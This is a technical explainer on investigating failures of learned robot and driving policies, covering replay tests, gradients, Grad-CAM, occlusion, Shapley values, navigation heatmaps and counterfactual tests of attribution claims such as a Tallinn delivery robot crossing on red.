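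Suppose a robot passes a lobby poster at second 2, mistakes it for a sign pointing left, and turns left across somebody's path at second 20. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) reports that a real robot often mistook posters for direction signs or room labels, though it only lost time reading them. In the example, replacing actions would identify the turn at second 20 as decisive, but the observation at that moment may contain nothing unusual.

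To find the poster, an investigator can replay the recorded observations to the policy from different starting points, with an empty memory each time. If the policy turns left when the replay starts before second 2 but goes straight when it starts later, something around second 2 probably caused the turn. This needs no simulator, because the replay keeps the robot's recorded movements and ends at the turn. An empty memory can itself make a policy behave strangely, so the test is worth repeating with the memory from a similar, uneventful run.

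An agent's decision can also depend on events saved from an earlier drive. Guo and colleagues' simulated driver retrieves such events, and they also tested its decisions on recordings of dangerous moments in real traffic. In one set of 38 such moments, the retrieved memories prompted two lane changes and one switch from slowing down to carrying on, which left the average peak risk slightly higher than without those memories. An investigator would need both the recordings and the saved events to explain those three decisions, so the log should include whatever the agent retrieved.

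### When several steps contributed

Replacing one action at a time works badly when either of two errors would have caused the failure by itself. Correcting one leaves the other to cause the collision, so neither step appears decisive. The investigator can replace two actions together, but 100 steps make 4,950 pairs. With four alternatives to each action, testing every pair takes 79,200 runs, even if the traffic stays the same.

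Some researchers use a fixed rule instead. *GG-Nav* (2026) assigns each failed search for an object in a simulator to one stage. It checks in order whether the target ever came into view and whether the robot identified it, kept track of it, got within a metre of it, and stopped in the right place. The first failed check determines the label. The rule takes little effort to apply and gives consistent labels, but it identifies a stage of the search rather than a specific moment, and a robot that lost track of its target and then drove badly counts only as a tracking failure.

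*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes each failure to the earliest error that the robot never corrected and that stopped it from completing the task. If a robot fumbles an object, then picks it up but fails to put it down properly, the failure is attributed to the placement. Three reviewers applied a set of broad categories to 30 failed episodes and agreed unanimously on seven of the eight that involved navigation or positioning. This agreement supports their choice of broad category, but they could all have picked the same wrong cause, and they didn't have to agree on an exact time step.

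*Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* counts up to three causes for each failure. On the real robot, false detections made up 33% of the causes and missed detections 27%, while the planner and controller accounted for none. In simulation, the planner and controller were the largest group, at 29%. The real-robot percentages are consistent with a total of only 15 causes, so the exact shares mean little, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a robot fails for the same reasons in a building as in a simulator.

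## Finding the part of the input that drove an action

After finding the decisive moment, an investigator has to find which part of the observation at that moment led to the movement. For the robot that crossed on red in Tallinn, the candidates include the lit billboard, the vehicle signal behind the pedestrian signal and the empty road. The main methods for scoring each part's influence on the action are gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and Shapley values. On a camera image, the scores form a heatmap. A heatmap can misrepresent the network, and the next section covers how to test one.

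### Choosing the output to explain

Each of these methods explains one output at a time, so the investigator first has to choose which one. A policy that outputs a speed and a turning rate gets two sets of scores for the same observation. Suppose a robot slows down for a person ahead and turns left because of a wall on its right. The speed scores should highlight the person and the turning scores the wall. An investigator who looked only at the turning scores could wrongly conclude that the robot had overlooked the person.

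| Output | What a high score suggests about that part of the input |
|---|---|
| Steering | It changed the robot's direction |
| Braking or speed | It made the robot slow down or speed up |
| Value estimate (the network's forecast of its future reward) | It changed the forecast |
| Novelty score (how unlike the training data the observation is) | It made the observation look unfamiliar |

A sudden drop in an agent's value estimate often comes just before a failure, but tracing that drop to its inputs may not show what drove the agent's action. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found that the image regions that mattered most to an agent's value estimate were generally very different from those that mattered to its actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) goes further and argues that scores computed for a value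 estimate explain only that estimate and have no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance.

A novelty score can mislead in a similar way. If a pedestrian carries a bright umbrella unlike any in the training data, the umbrella may account for most of the score even though the robot is braking in response to the pedestrian's legs.

Explaining an action is also different from explaining its result. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a driverless car that turns right at a junction because of a road sign. The left-hand route is equally long, so the sign influenced the turn but did not affect the distance travelled. Likewise, if the robot in the previous section that was misled by a poster would have hit somebody whichever way it turned, the poster would explain the turn but not the collision.

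### Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the chosen output *y* changes when one input value *x*ᵢ changes slightly:

*g*ᵢ = ∂*y* / ∂*x*ᵢ.

Suppose *y* is a robot's speed, *x*ᵢ is the distance to the nearest object ahead, and the gradient is 0.4. If the object were 10 centimetres closer, the robot would drive about 0.04 metres per second slower. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for every input value at once. This takes little enough computation to do while the robot is driving.

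Gradients typically mislead because they only describe the effect of very small changes. For example, a policy might set the speed, in metres per second, to the distance ahead in metres minus 0.5, but never below 0 or above 1. With an obstacle 1 metre away, the gradient is 1. With an obstacle 0.4 metres away, the robot has stopped, and it would stay stopped if the obstacle moved a centimetre either way. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the obstacle is the only reason the robot is standing still. This problem is likely to come up when investigating a frozen robot.

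Gradients of camera images can also produce scattered heatmaps that are hard to interpret because, as Greydanus and colleagues point out, the pixel changes that most affect an output often have no physical meaning and tend to make a realistic image unrealistic. A lidar reading is easier to deal with, because making it smaller means that something is closer.

### Showing gradient scores to people in virtual reality

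De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, used gradients to show people which objects a simulated robot was responding to. The robot's lidar measured distances in 360 directions, and the software kept only the shortest distance in each of 15 sectors. A network trained by reinforcement learning took those 15 distances and the position of the goal, and output a speed and a turning rate.

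The researchers computed the gradient of the speed with respect to each lidar value. They used the absolute values of these gradients as scores, rescaled so that the lowest at each moment was 0 and the highest was 1. They gave each object the highest score of any laser ray that hit it. Participants wearing a virtual-reality headset saw a white outline around each object, thicker for higher scores.

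Twenty-four people took part, with an average age of 24.6 and, on average, little experience of robotics. Each person tried all four combinations of showing or hiding the outlines and the laser rays. Each combination had 12 scenes, with five obstacles per scene. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the participant then ranked the obstacles by their importance to the robot.

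De Heuvel and colleagues compared each ranking with the order given by the gradient scores, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without, a statistically significant difference. Five obstacles make ten pairs. Ignoring ties, participants put about 7.6 of those pairs in the same order as the gradient scores with the outlines and 7.1 without. Showing the laser rays made no significant difference to the rankings.

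Participants filled in a questionnaire on how well they could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was doing. Their scores averaged 4.6 out of 7 with neither display, 5.5 with either one alone and 5.6 with both. Their answers about trust in the robot did not differ significantly, though a study of 24 people could easily miss a small effect.

Rankings improved by only half a pair in ten, which is surprisingly small given that the outlines came from the same scores that de Heuvel and colleagues used as the correct answer. The study was designed to test how well people read such a display, so it provides no evidence that the scores described the policy correctly.

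Several of the simplifications would also cause trouble in an accident investigation. Without the signs, an object that made the robot speed up looks the same as one that made it slow down. The rescaling always gives the top-scoring sector a 1, so a robot that is barely responding to anything can still appear to respond strongly to one chair. And because the scores explain only speed, an object that made the robot swerve without slowing down might have no outline. An investigator should keep the original signed values for both outputs.

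### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which process an image by sliding small learned filters across it. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording how strongly a certain pattern appears at each place. Early layers tend to pick up edges and colours, and the last convolutional layer picks up larger things such as parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the feature maps of that last layer into one heatmap:

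1. Run the image through the network and choose an output *y*.
2. For each feature map *A*ᵏ, compute the gradient of *y* with respect to every cell, and average over all *Z* cells. The average is the map's weight: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
4. Replace every negative value with zero, an operation called ReLU: *L* = ReLU(Σ αₖ*A*ᵏ).

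This example uses two 2×2 feature maps. The first has a 2 at the top left, zeros elsewhere, and a weight of 0.5. The second has a 3 at the bottom right, zeros elsewhere, and a weight of −0.2.

| Cell | First map × 0.5 | Second map × −0.2 | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

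The heatmap marks only the top left. If *y* is the braking command, something in the top left, perhaps a person, made the robot brake harder. The heatmap leaves out whatever in the bottom right made it brake less, such as open floor.

That omission matters when a robot has failed to brake, because the investigator then wants to know which part of the input suppressed the braking. Explaining −*y* instead of *y* reveals it. Both weights change sign, so the top left becomes −1.0 and disappears, and the bottom right becomes 0.6 and is the only cell marked.

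Selvaraju and colleagues developed Grad-CAM mainly for networks that label photographs, but *y* can be any output with a gradient, including a steering angle or a novelty score. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. They estimate that this takes about a tenth of the computation needed to cover parts of the image in turn, or less. A later section describes a recovery system with Grad-CAM built in.

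The heatmap is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer's grid was 14 cells by 14, so each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel square of an image 224 pixels wide. A pedestrian far down the street could share a cell with a lamp post. Selvaraju and colleagues also drew a box around the marked region in photographs and measured how well it matched the labelled object. The result was wrong for 56.5% of images, including the 30.4% where the network had named the wrong object.

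Averaging the gradients causes a subtler error, which is a particular problem for steering. Suppose one feature map responds to people, and the robot should steer right for a person on the left and left for a person on the right. The gradients might then be +0.6 in the left-hand cells and −0.6 in the right-hand cells, which average to zero. The map gets no weight, so the heatmap doesn't show the person who made the robot swerve. Braking is less prone to this error because the robot should brake for a person ahead whichever side they are on.

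### Covering or blurring part of the image

A more direct approach, called occlusion, is to hide a small part of the image, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. The simplest version covers each part with a grey square, but the network may respond to the colour and edges of the square itself, which might look like a box on a pavement.

Greydanus and colleagues blurred each part instead, which removes detail and adds few new edges. They were studying agents that play old Atari video games from the images on the screen. For a location (*i*, *j*), the score is

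*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π(*I*) − π(*I*′)‖²,

where *I* is the original image, *I*′ is the image blurred around that location, and π gives the network's raw scores for the possible actions. If blurring a spot changes the scores for two actions from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1.5, the result is ½ × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so an investigator has to look at the two sets of raw scores to learn which action the blurred object favoured.

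The images were 80 pixels square. Blurring around every pixel would have taken 6,400 extra runs of the network per image, so the researchers used every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 256 runs. That is fast enough for a handful of images around a decisive moment but slow for a long recording.

In one experiment, the researchers knew in advance what the heatmaps should show. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of the screen. These pixels revealed the expert's move to some agents but were random for the others, which had to learn from the game itself. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the heatmaps clearly marked the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them. This is good evidence that the method can identify an agent that does well for the wrong reason.

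The heatmaps also helped non-specialists. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play the game Breakout, 11 correctly said the agent without useful hints was more robust. After watching the same videos with heatmaps, 18 did. Eight still chose the wrong agent, and the rest couldn't tell.

Greydanus and colleagues used the heatmaps to form hypotheses about why some agents played badly. In the racing game Enduro, one agent responded to the distant mountains but not to the car it was about to meet. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts chasing them. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them. The missing penalty is a plausible explanation, but confirming it would have required retraining the agents with one.

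Blurring one small spot at a time can miss the influence of a large object. If a person fills half the image, blurring an elbow leaves enough of the person for the network to recognise. Every spot on the person may therefore get a low score, even though removing the whole person would change the action completely. Repeating the test with larger blurred areas would reveal the person's influence.

A later method, from *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to robots that follow spoken or written commands. It repeatedly masks regions of the camera image to estimate how much each one influences the robot's next movement, and calculates what share of that influence comes from things irrelevant to the task. In tests where robots handled objects, this share helped predict how well a policy would cope with unfamiliar conditions. Nobody appears to have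 checked whether it does the same for robots driving among people.

### When two sensors report the same obstacle

Hiding one input at a time, like replacing one action at a time, fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a robot brakes if its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, and both do. The robot still brakes if either report is removed, so occlusion gives both sensors a score of zero, even though their reports caused the braking.

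Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of inputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who took part. Let *v*(*C*) be the output when the network has only the inputs in the set *C*. With *n* inputs in total, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*)],

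where the sum runs over every set *C* that leaves out *i*. An equivalent and simpler description is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when *i* joins, and average this over all possible orders.

For the braking robot, write 1 for braking and 0 for driving on. With two sensors there are two orders:

| Order | Change when the camera joins | Change when the lidar joins |
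|---|---|---|
| Camera first | 1 | 0 |
| Lidar first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each sensor gets half the credit for the whole effect. Beechey and colleagues show that Shapley values are the only scores that always meet a short list of fairness conditions. Two of those conditions together require the equal split here. The scores must add up to the total change in the output, and inputs with interchangeable effects must get equal scores.

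The equal split doesn't show whether the robot needs both sensors or just one. Suppose a second robot brakes only if the camera and the lidar both report an obstacle. Whichever sensor is added second makes this robot brake, so each sensor again averages ½. But if one sensor fails, the first robot still brakes, while the second drives into the obstacle. With so few inputs, it is better to look at the output for every combination than to rely on the Shapley values alone.

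The scores also depend on what the investigator puts in place of a missing input. In the example, a missing sensor reported no obstacle. Beechey and colleagues discuss two more general options. The investigator can fill in the missing value at random from everything the agent has encountered, or use values that fit the inputs still present.

These can disagree about whether the network uses an input. Suppose a policy brakes whenever the camera reports an obstacle and ignores the lidar. The two sensors always agree, and they report an obstacle half the time. Now both report one, and the robot brakes.

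- With random filling, knowing only the lidar's report leaves the chance of braking at 50%, the same as knowing nothing. The lidar scores 0 and the camera scores 0.5.
- With fitting values, a lidar report implies a camera report, so knowing either one raises the chance of braking from 50% to 100%. Each sensor scores 0.25.

An investigator who wants to know what the network itself responded to should therefore prefer random filling in this case. But random filling can create impossible observations, such as a clear camera image with an obstacle at the same place in the laser scan, and a network's response to those may mean very little. For that reason, Beechey and colleagues mainly use values that fit the rest of the observation. They stress that users have to understand the assumption behind whichever option they choose.

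The biggest practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because *n* inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. The policy in the virtual-reality study has 17 inputs, which make 131,072 combinations, a manageable number for a small network. A camera image divided into 256 patches would have about 10⁷⁷. Researchers therefore estimate the average from a random sample of orders, or group the pixels into a few objects first.

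In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train an additional network to predict the Shapley values directly. Training takes work up front, but the network can then score any new observation without working through the combinations. They prove that the predictions would be exact if the network were flexible enough and perfectly trained, conditions that no real network meets. If a company updates its agent's policy, it also needs to update the additional network.

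### Robots that follow written directions

The methods described so far explain an action from a single observation. In vision-language navigation, a robot follows written directions such as "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television". Its network receives the directions, the current image and some earlier images. When the robot stops, the television may appear only in an earlier image, and the images also show the pool table, which no longer matters.

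Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that existing methods gave nearly the same heatmap whichever part of the directions the robot had reached. For one of them, called TAM, heatmaps from different stages of a route were 96.8% similar on average. Their own method takes the stage into account:

1. It starts from the network's attention weights, which set how much information each word of the directions draws from each patch of each image. It multiplies every weight by the gradient of the chosen action's score and keeps the positive results. Each pair of word and patch then has a score.
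2. For each image, it finds which words account for the scores and averages their positions in the directions. An average of 0 corresponds to the first word and 1 to the last, so the result is a rough estimate of the stage that the image belongs to.
3. It gives each earlier image a weight that shrinks with the difference between its stage and the current one. If the current stage is 0.8, an image from stage 0.7 gets a weight of 88% and one from stage 0.2 gets 12%.
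4. It uses the weighted earlier images to adjust the scores in the current image, strengthening the words that they support.
5. It removes isolated bright spots from the heatmap unless they are closely tied to a particular word.

Averaging positions is a weakness of the method. If an image's score is split equally between the first and last words, the average is 0.5, and the method treats the image as evidence for the middle of the route.

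Yao and colleagues compared the methods in simulated buildings, using two standard collections of routes called R2R and RxR. They used two measures. For faithfulness, they masked the highlighted regions, measured how much less likely the policy became to choose the same action, and subtracted the effect of masking random regions. For precision, they measured how much of the highlighted area fell on objects related to the directions. These are the results for one policy, NaVILA, in per cent:

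| Method | Faithfulness, R2R | Precision, R2R | Faithfulness, RxR | Precision, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 31.98 | 43.70 | 28.46 | 42.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 35.91 | 27.83 | 28.62 |
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 9.12 | 21.13 | 7.04 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 7.13 | 23.32 | 6.24 |

The new method scores best in every column, but on RxR it is barely more faithful than Grad-CAM. Its advantage there is nearly all in precision, which is a questionable measure for investigating failures. If a robot ignores its directions and follows a patch of sunlight, its heatmap should have low precision, because the sunlight has nothing to do with the directions. A method that tends to highlight objects named in the directions would score well but hide the fault.

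The stage estimates also contribute less than the method's name suggests. On R2R, the first step alone reached a faithfulness of 26.61%, adding the earlier images raised it to 27.81%, and removing isolated spots raised it to 31.98%. Most of the lead over Grad-CAM therefore comes from how the method combines attention and gradients.

One advantage of this method is that it needs less computation than masking, which runs the network once for every region of every image. With eight images of 256 regions each, masking takes 2,048 runs for a single decision, whereas this method takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

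Yao and colleagues also ran their method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and compared the method's heatmaps with DEX-AR's along two routes. The heatmaps from Yao and colleagues' method moved from one object to the next as the robot followed its directions. They report no measurements for these trials, which show that the method runs on a real robot's images but not how accurate it is on them.

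They then used the method to diagnose three failed decisions:

- **A later step too early.** The robot should have gone through the doorway on its right and then across a hallway, but it turned left. The words with the highest scores came from the later instruction about the hallway.
- **The object without the action.** The directions told the robot to pass a stove on its way into the dining room. It turned towards the stove. The word "stove" had a high score, and "passing by" had a low one.
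- **An instruction only partly followed.** The robot should have turned right into the living room but went straight on. The scores were still concentrated on "kitchen", from the previous instruction, and the words about turning had little influence.

These diagnoses are much more useful than just reporting that the robot went the wrong way, because each one can be tested with a specific experiment. If the word "stove" made the robot turn towards the stove, removing the word from the directions should prevent the turn. Yao and colleagues don't report such experiments, so the three explanations remain hypotheses.

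### Overlooking somebody, or detecting them and deciding badly

When a robot hits a person, an engineer wants to know whether the robot failed to detect them or detected them and chose the wrong movement. The first fault calls for better perception, and the second for better decisions. In a pipeline, the engineer can usually tell which it was from the recorded detections, but an end-to-end network produces no separate detections to check.

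In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two by comparing an agent's heatmaps with where expert players look. They trained agents on six Atari games and made heatmaps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. They also trained a network on eye-tracking recordings of expert players to predict where an expert would look in any image. They needed predictions because the agents got into situations that the experts had avoided.

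For each of five games, the researchers compared 100 images from just before the agent lost a life with 100 images from ordinary play. They left out the sixth game, Freeway, because the agent hardly ever failed. They reasoned that if the agent's heatmaps match human attention less closely than usual before a failure, the agent is probably overlooking something important, which they call bad perception. If the match is closer than usual, they conclude that the agent is responding to the right things but acting wrongly, which they call bad policy.

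One of their measures penalises the agent only for missing what people look at, and not for responding to other things as well. With *Q* as the human share of attention on each part of the image and *P* as the agent's share, it is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

KL = Σ *Q* log(*Q* / *P*).

Suppose a person puts 90% of their attention on a pedestrian and 10% on everything else. An agent that matches this split exactly scores 0, one that divides its attention evenly scores 0.37, and one that puts only 10% on the pedestrian scores 1.76.

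In Montezuma's Revenge, where a character explores a maze full of enemies, the match got worse before failures. In one image, the agent didn't respond to an enemy that people would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and the submarine game Seaquest, the match got better before failures. One Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to the ghost much as a person would and then ran into it. Breakout produced failures of both kinds. In one image the agent didn't respond to the ball, and in another it responded but missed a ball it could have reached.

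Greydanus and colleagues had found Ms. Pac-Man agents that did not respond to the ghosts at all. The two groups trained their agents differently, so a diagnosis of one agent may not apply to another, even if both perform the same task.

The comparison is a sensible way to choose which failures to look at first, but it can't establish which kind of fault occurred, mainly because blurring measures whether something affects the action. If an agent has detected a ghost but has learned that ghosts don't matter, blurring the ghost changes nothing, and the heatmap looks the same as it would if the agent had never detected it. Engineers could therefore blame perception when a robot detects a pedestrian and drives on regardless, and they might spend months improving a detector that already works.

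Similarly, a close match shows that the agent responded to the same region as a person would, but the agent may have responded to the ghost's colour without treating the ghost as dangerous. Dangerous moments may also produce a closer match whatever the fault, because there is often one obvious thing to look at. The images come from just before the failure, when the agent may already have made the mistake.

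Human gaze is also an imperfect standard. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people keep track of things without looking at them, so gaze shows only part of what they are attending to. Their predicted gaze only approximated real gaze, with a correlation of 0.56 on images the network hadn't trained on. In ordinary play, the correlation between trained agents' attention and predicted human attention was only 0.32, so a mismatch is normal and only a change in it is informative.

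Models that predict where drivers look also make errors. *FSDAM* (2025) presents one such model and describes failures where the model marked something visually striking but irrelevant to the driving. If an investigator judged a policy against the model's predictions, the policy could look inattentive for correctly ignoring the striking object.

*EyeCue* (2026) compares Grad-CAM heatmaps with real drivers' gaze in cases where a network for detecting distracted drivers failed. At night and in busy streets, the strongest part of the heatmap was often on reflections, bright lights or background objects rather than where the driver was looking. This resembles Starship's explanation for the Tallinn crash. But the network doesn't steer anything, and a distracted driver's gaze may be a poor guide to what matters on the road.

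It is also possible to check for a response to a pedestrian without using human gaze. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares the path that a driving policy plans for a scene with the path it plans when the pedestrian has been taken out. The test counts only scenes where a reaction is necessary, meaning that the path planned without the pedestrian would enter their personal space. With *D* as the average distance in metres between the two paths, their similarity is

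*e*^(−*D*/0.5).

Identical paths have a similarity score of 1, and paths half a metre apart score 0.37. A second score measures whether the pedestrian's presence makes the planned path safer, since a path can change without getting safer. A policy that doesn't respond to pedestrians scores 1 on similarity and 0 on safety.

This is stronger evidence than a mismatch with human gaze, because it tests the policy's response to the whole pedestrian and doesn't depend on where a person would have looked. It still can't distinguish a policy that failed to detect the pedestrian from one that detected them and drove on. An investigator could train a small classifier to tell from the network's internal values whether a pedestrian is present. If the classifier fails, the network probably didn't retain that information. If it succeeds, the information was available, and the fault more likely lies in how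 the network used it.

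## Testing an attribution by changing the input

If a heatmap of the Tallinn robot's camera image is brightest on the lit billboard behind the signals, that doesn't confirm that the software mistook the billboard for a green light. The billboard could have influenced the output in another way, for instance by making the red signal harder to detect.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely check the conclusions they draw from heatmaps. They reviewed 90 papers and identified 46 claims about agents that were based on heatmaps. In all 46, researchers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims were accompanied by any further experiment. One claim was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues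 call this unfalsifiable because it is unclear what experiment could show whether a network had "misunderstood" something.

### From a heatmap to a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues propose a procedure with three steps:

1. Write the claim in a fixed form: *X* is bright on the heatmap, so the agent has learned to recognise *R*, which results in behaviour *B*.
2. Change the scene in a way that should leave *R* recognisable, and work out what would happen if the claim were true.
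3. Compare the prediction with the new heatmaps and the new behaviour.

They ran their tests in Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game then draws a normal image of the altered scene, whereas blurring or covering pixels produces an image that the game could never draw. They distinguish three kinds of change, which apply equally well to a pavement:

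| Kind of change | What it alters | Example on a pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Blurring a patch of the image |
| Semantics-preserving | The scene, but not the concept under test | Mirroring the street, so that a person on the left is now on the right |
| Fat-hand | The scene, the concept and perhaps other things that matter | Moving the robot to another street to test the effect of one lamp post |

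### Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a good player opens a tunnel through the wall. Heatmaps of trained agents are often bright at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels by shifting the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene didn't reproduce the original pattern either.

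The general claim about tunnels is therefore wrong for this agent. The heatmap may have been accurate, because the network could have learned to respond to a gap in one particular place, but it was a mistake to infer a general skill from it.

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man. The heatmaps were bright on the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used the score to track where it was in a memorised route. While the agent played, Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because it died early. Yet the brightness on the score varied over time almost as it did in the unaltered game. Across three heatmap methods, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was never stronger than 0.29.

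This result partly supports the heatmaps, because they marked the score and the score did matter. But their brightness did not show which scores would harm the agent.

In the third test, enemies in Amidar had seemed brighter when they were close, as if the agent were watching for collisions. Atrey and colleagues conclude that brightness and distance were unrelated, but their figures for the blurring method show a weak relationship. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies were slightly brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The original pattern probably came from something else that varied with distance.

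These tests cover two games, so they show that heatmaps can mislead people but not how often they do.

### What heatmaps are still good for

Atrey and colleagues recommend heatmaps as an exploratory tool, and many of the method's users would accept that description. The best argument for heatmaps is the experiment described in the previous section, in which they revealed the agents that relied on hint pixels. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, list this experiment among the method's successes. They also point out that a heatmap of the current input leaves out earlier causes, such as a key the agent picked up a minute ago.

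Heatmaps can also save a lot of computation. Testing each of 256 image patches with 40 simulated runs takes 10,240 runs, while testing only the five brightest takes 200. This is only useful if the true cause is usually among the brightest patches. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make this exploratory use of heatmaps more rigorous. It notes that most studies inspect a few images from a single agent by eye, and identifies only two that analysed heatmaps systematically.

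A sensible-looking heatmap is a poor guide to what a policy relies on. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026), the heatmaps of a robot-arm policy without memory matched human intuition fairly well. Two policies that used earlier observations coped better with changed backgrounds, even though their heatmaps could highlight trivial details. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) compares heatmaps for robots that follow written directions with regions that people had marked as important. One heatmap method, TAM, located named objects well but gave diffuse maps for abstract actions. Agreement with the marked regions can't establish that a policy used them.

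### A test protocol

To find out whether the billboard caused the Tallinn crossing, engineers would need a simulated copy of the junction and the robot's software. The test would then go as follows:

1. State the claim and what would refute it. "The robot crossed because of the lit billboard, so it should wait at the kerb when the billboard is off."
2. Change only that factor. The street lamps, signals and traffic stay as they were.
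3. Keep the image realistic. A switched-off billboard is a dark panel with faint reflections, so a flat black rectangle won't do.
4. Rerun the episode in closed loop, starting before the decisive moment. The billboard has to stay dark in every image from every camera.
5. Repeat with control changes of equal size, such as darkening a shop window of the same area and brightness.
6. Report how often the failure disappears, over many runs that differ slightly in timing and starting position.

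Suppose the results are these:

| Scene | Runs in which the robot crossed on red |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 of 40 |
| Billboard dark | 6 of 40 |
| Shop window dark | 33 of 40 |

Darkening the billboard cut the failure rate from 90% to 15%. Darkening the window cut it to 82.5%, so a small part of the effect may come from darkening any bright surface. The part specific to the billboard is 82.5 − 15 = 67.5 percentage points. The six remaining failures suggest a second cause, such as the lined-up signals. With forty runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% figure is about 7% to 29%.

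The small differences between runs matter because many simulators repeat themselves exactly. Forty identical runs would amount to a single run.

Engineers who have only the recording can edit its images, but this shows only whether the software's next command changes.

Few published tests include every step. The Amidar score test ran in closed loop but lacked a control change of equal size. The two largest driving tests from 2026 have controls but measure only the planned path.

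### Removing objects from driving scenes

Many researchers use a network's attention weights directly as a measure of each input's importance. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested this practice on the driving policy PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They deleted each object in turn and measured how the planned speed and path changed. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so deleting an object leaves no visual artifact.

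They also needed to know how much the plan changes for no good reason. PlanT's output depends slightly on the order of the list, which has no meaning on the road. Reordering alone changed the planned speed by up to 2.0 metres per second, and the path by up to 1.5 metres on average, in 99% of cases. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez therefore counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect than that. With Δ*v* as the change in speed and *D* as the average shift in the path, the rule is

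max(Δ*v* / 2.0, *D* / 1.5) > 1.

They then tested whether high attention weights picked out the same objects. The results for the method that adds up the weights across the network were:

| Road | Relevant objects found, when there was one | Relevant objects found, when there were two | Flagged objects that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, straight | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
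| One lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The middle columns use a lenient threshold for flagging objects. The last column uses a strict one and covers scenes where the method flagged a single object. Even then, at least 48% of the flagged objects had no effect above the threshold. In one junction scene, the method flagged a car ahead that was driving away and missed another that was crossing the policy's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest this happened because PlanT learned by imitating a program that sets its speed according to the vehicle in front.

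The high threshold probably makes attention look worse than it is, because an object that slowed the car by 1.5 metres per second (more than 5 kilometres an hour) would count as irrelevant. The study also provides little evidence about Grad-CAM or blurring, which work differently.

Deleting one object at a time has the same weakness as occlusion, described in the previous section. If either of two stopped cars is enough to make the policy brake, removing one changes nothing. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead keeps one object at a time and removes the others. Either stopped car would then make the policy brake on its own. But this misses objects that matter only together, such as a parked van and a cyclist who blocks the gap beside it.

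*Beyond the Leaderboard* applies removal to real camera images by erasing a pedestrian and filling in the background. To check the erasure, the researchers ran a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones. As a control, they pasted the same kind of filling onto empty road. This had 5–17% of the effect of erasing a pedestrian, so most of the effect came from the pedestrian and not from the filling.

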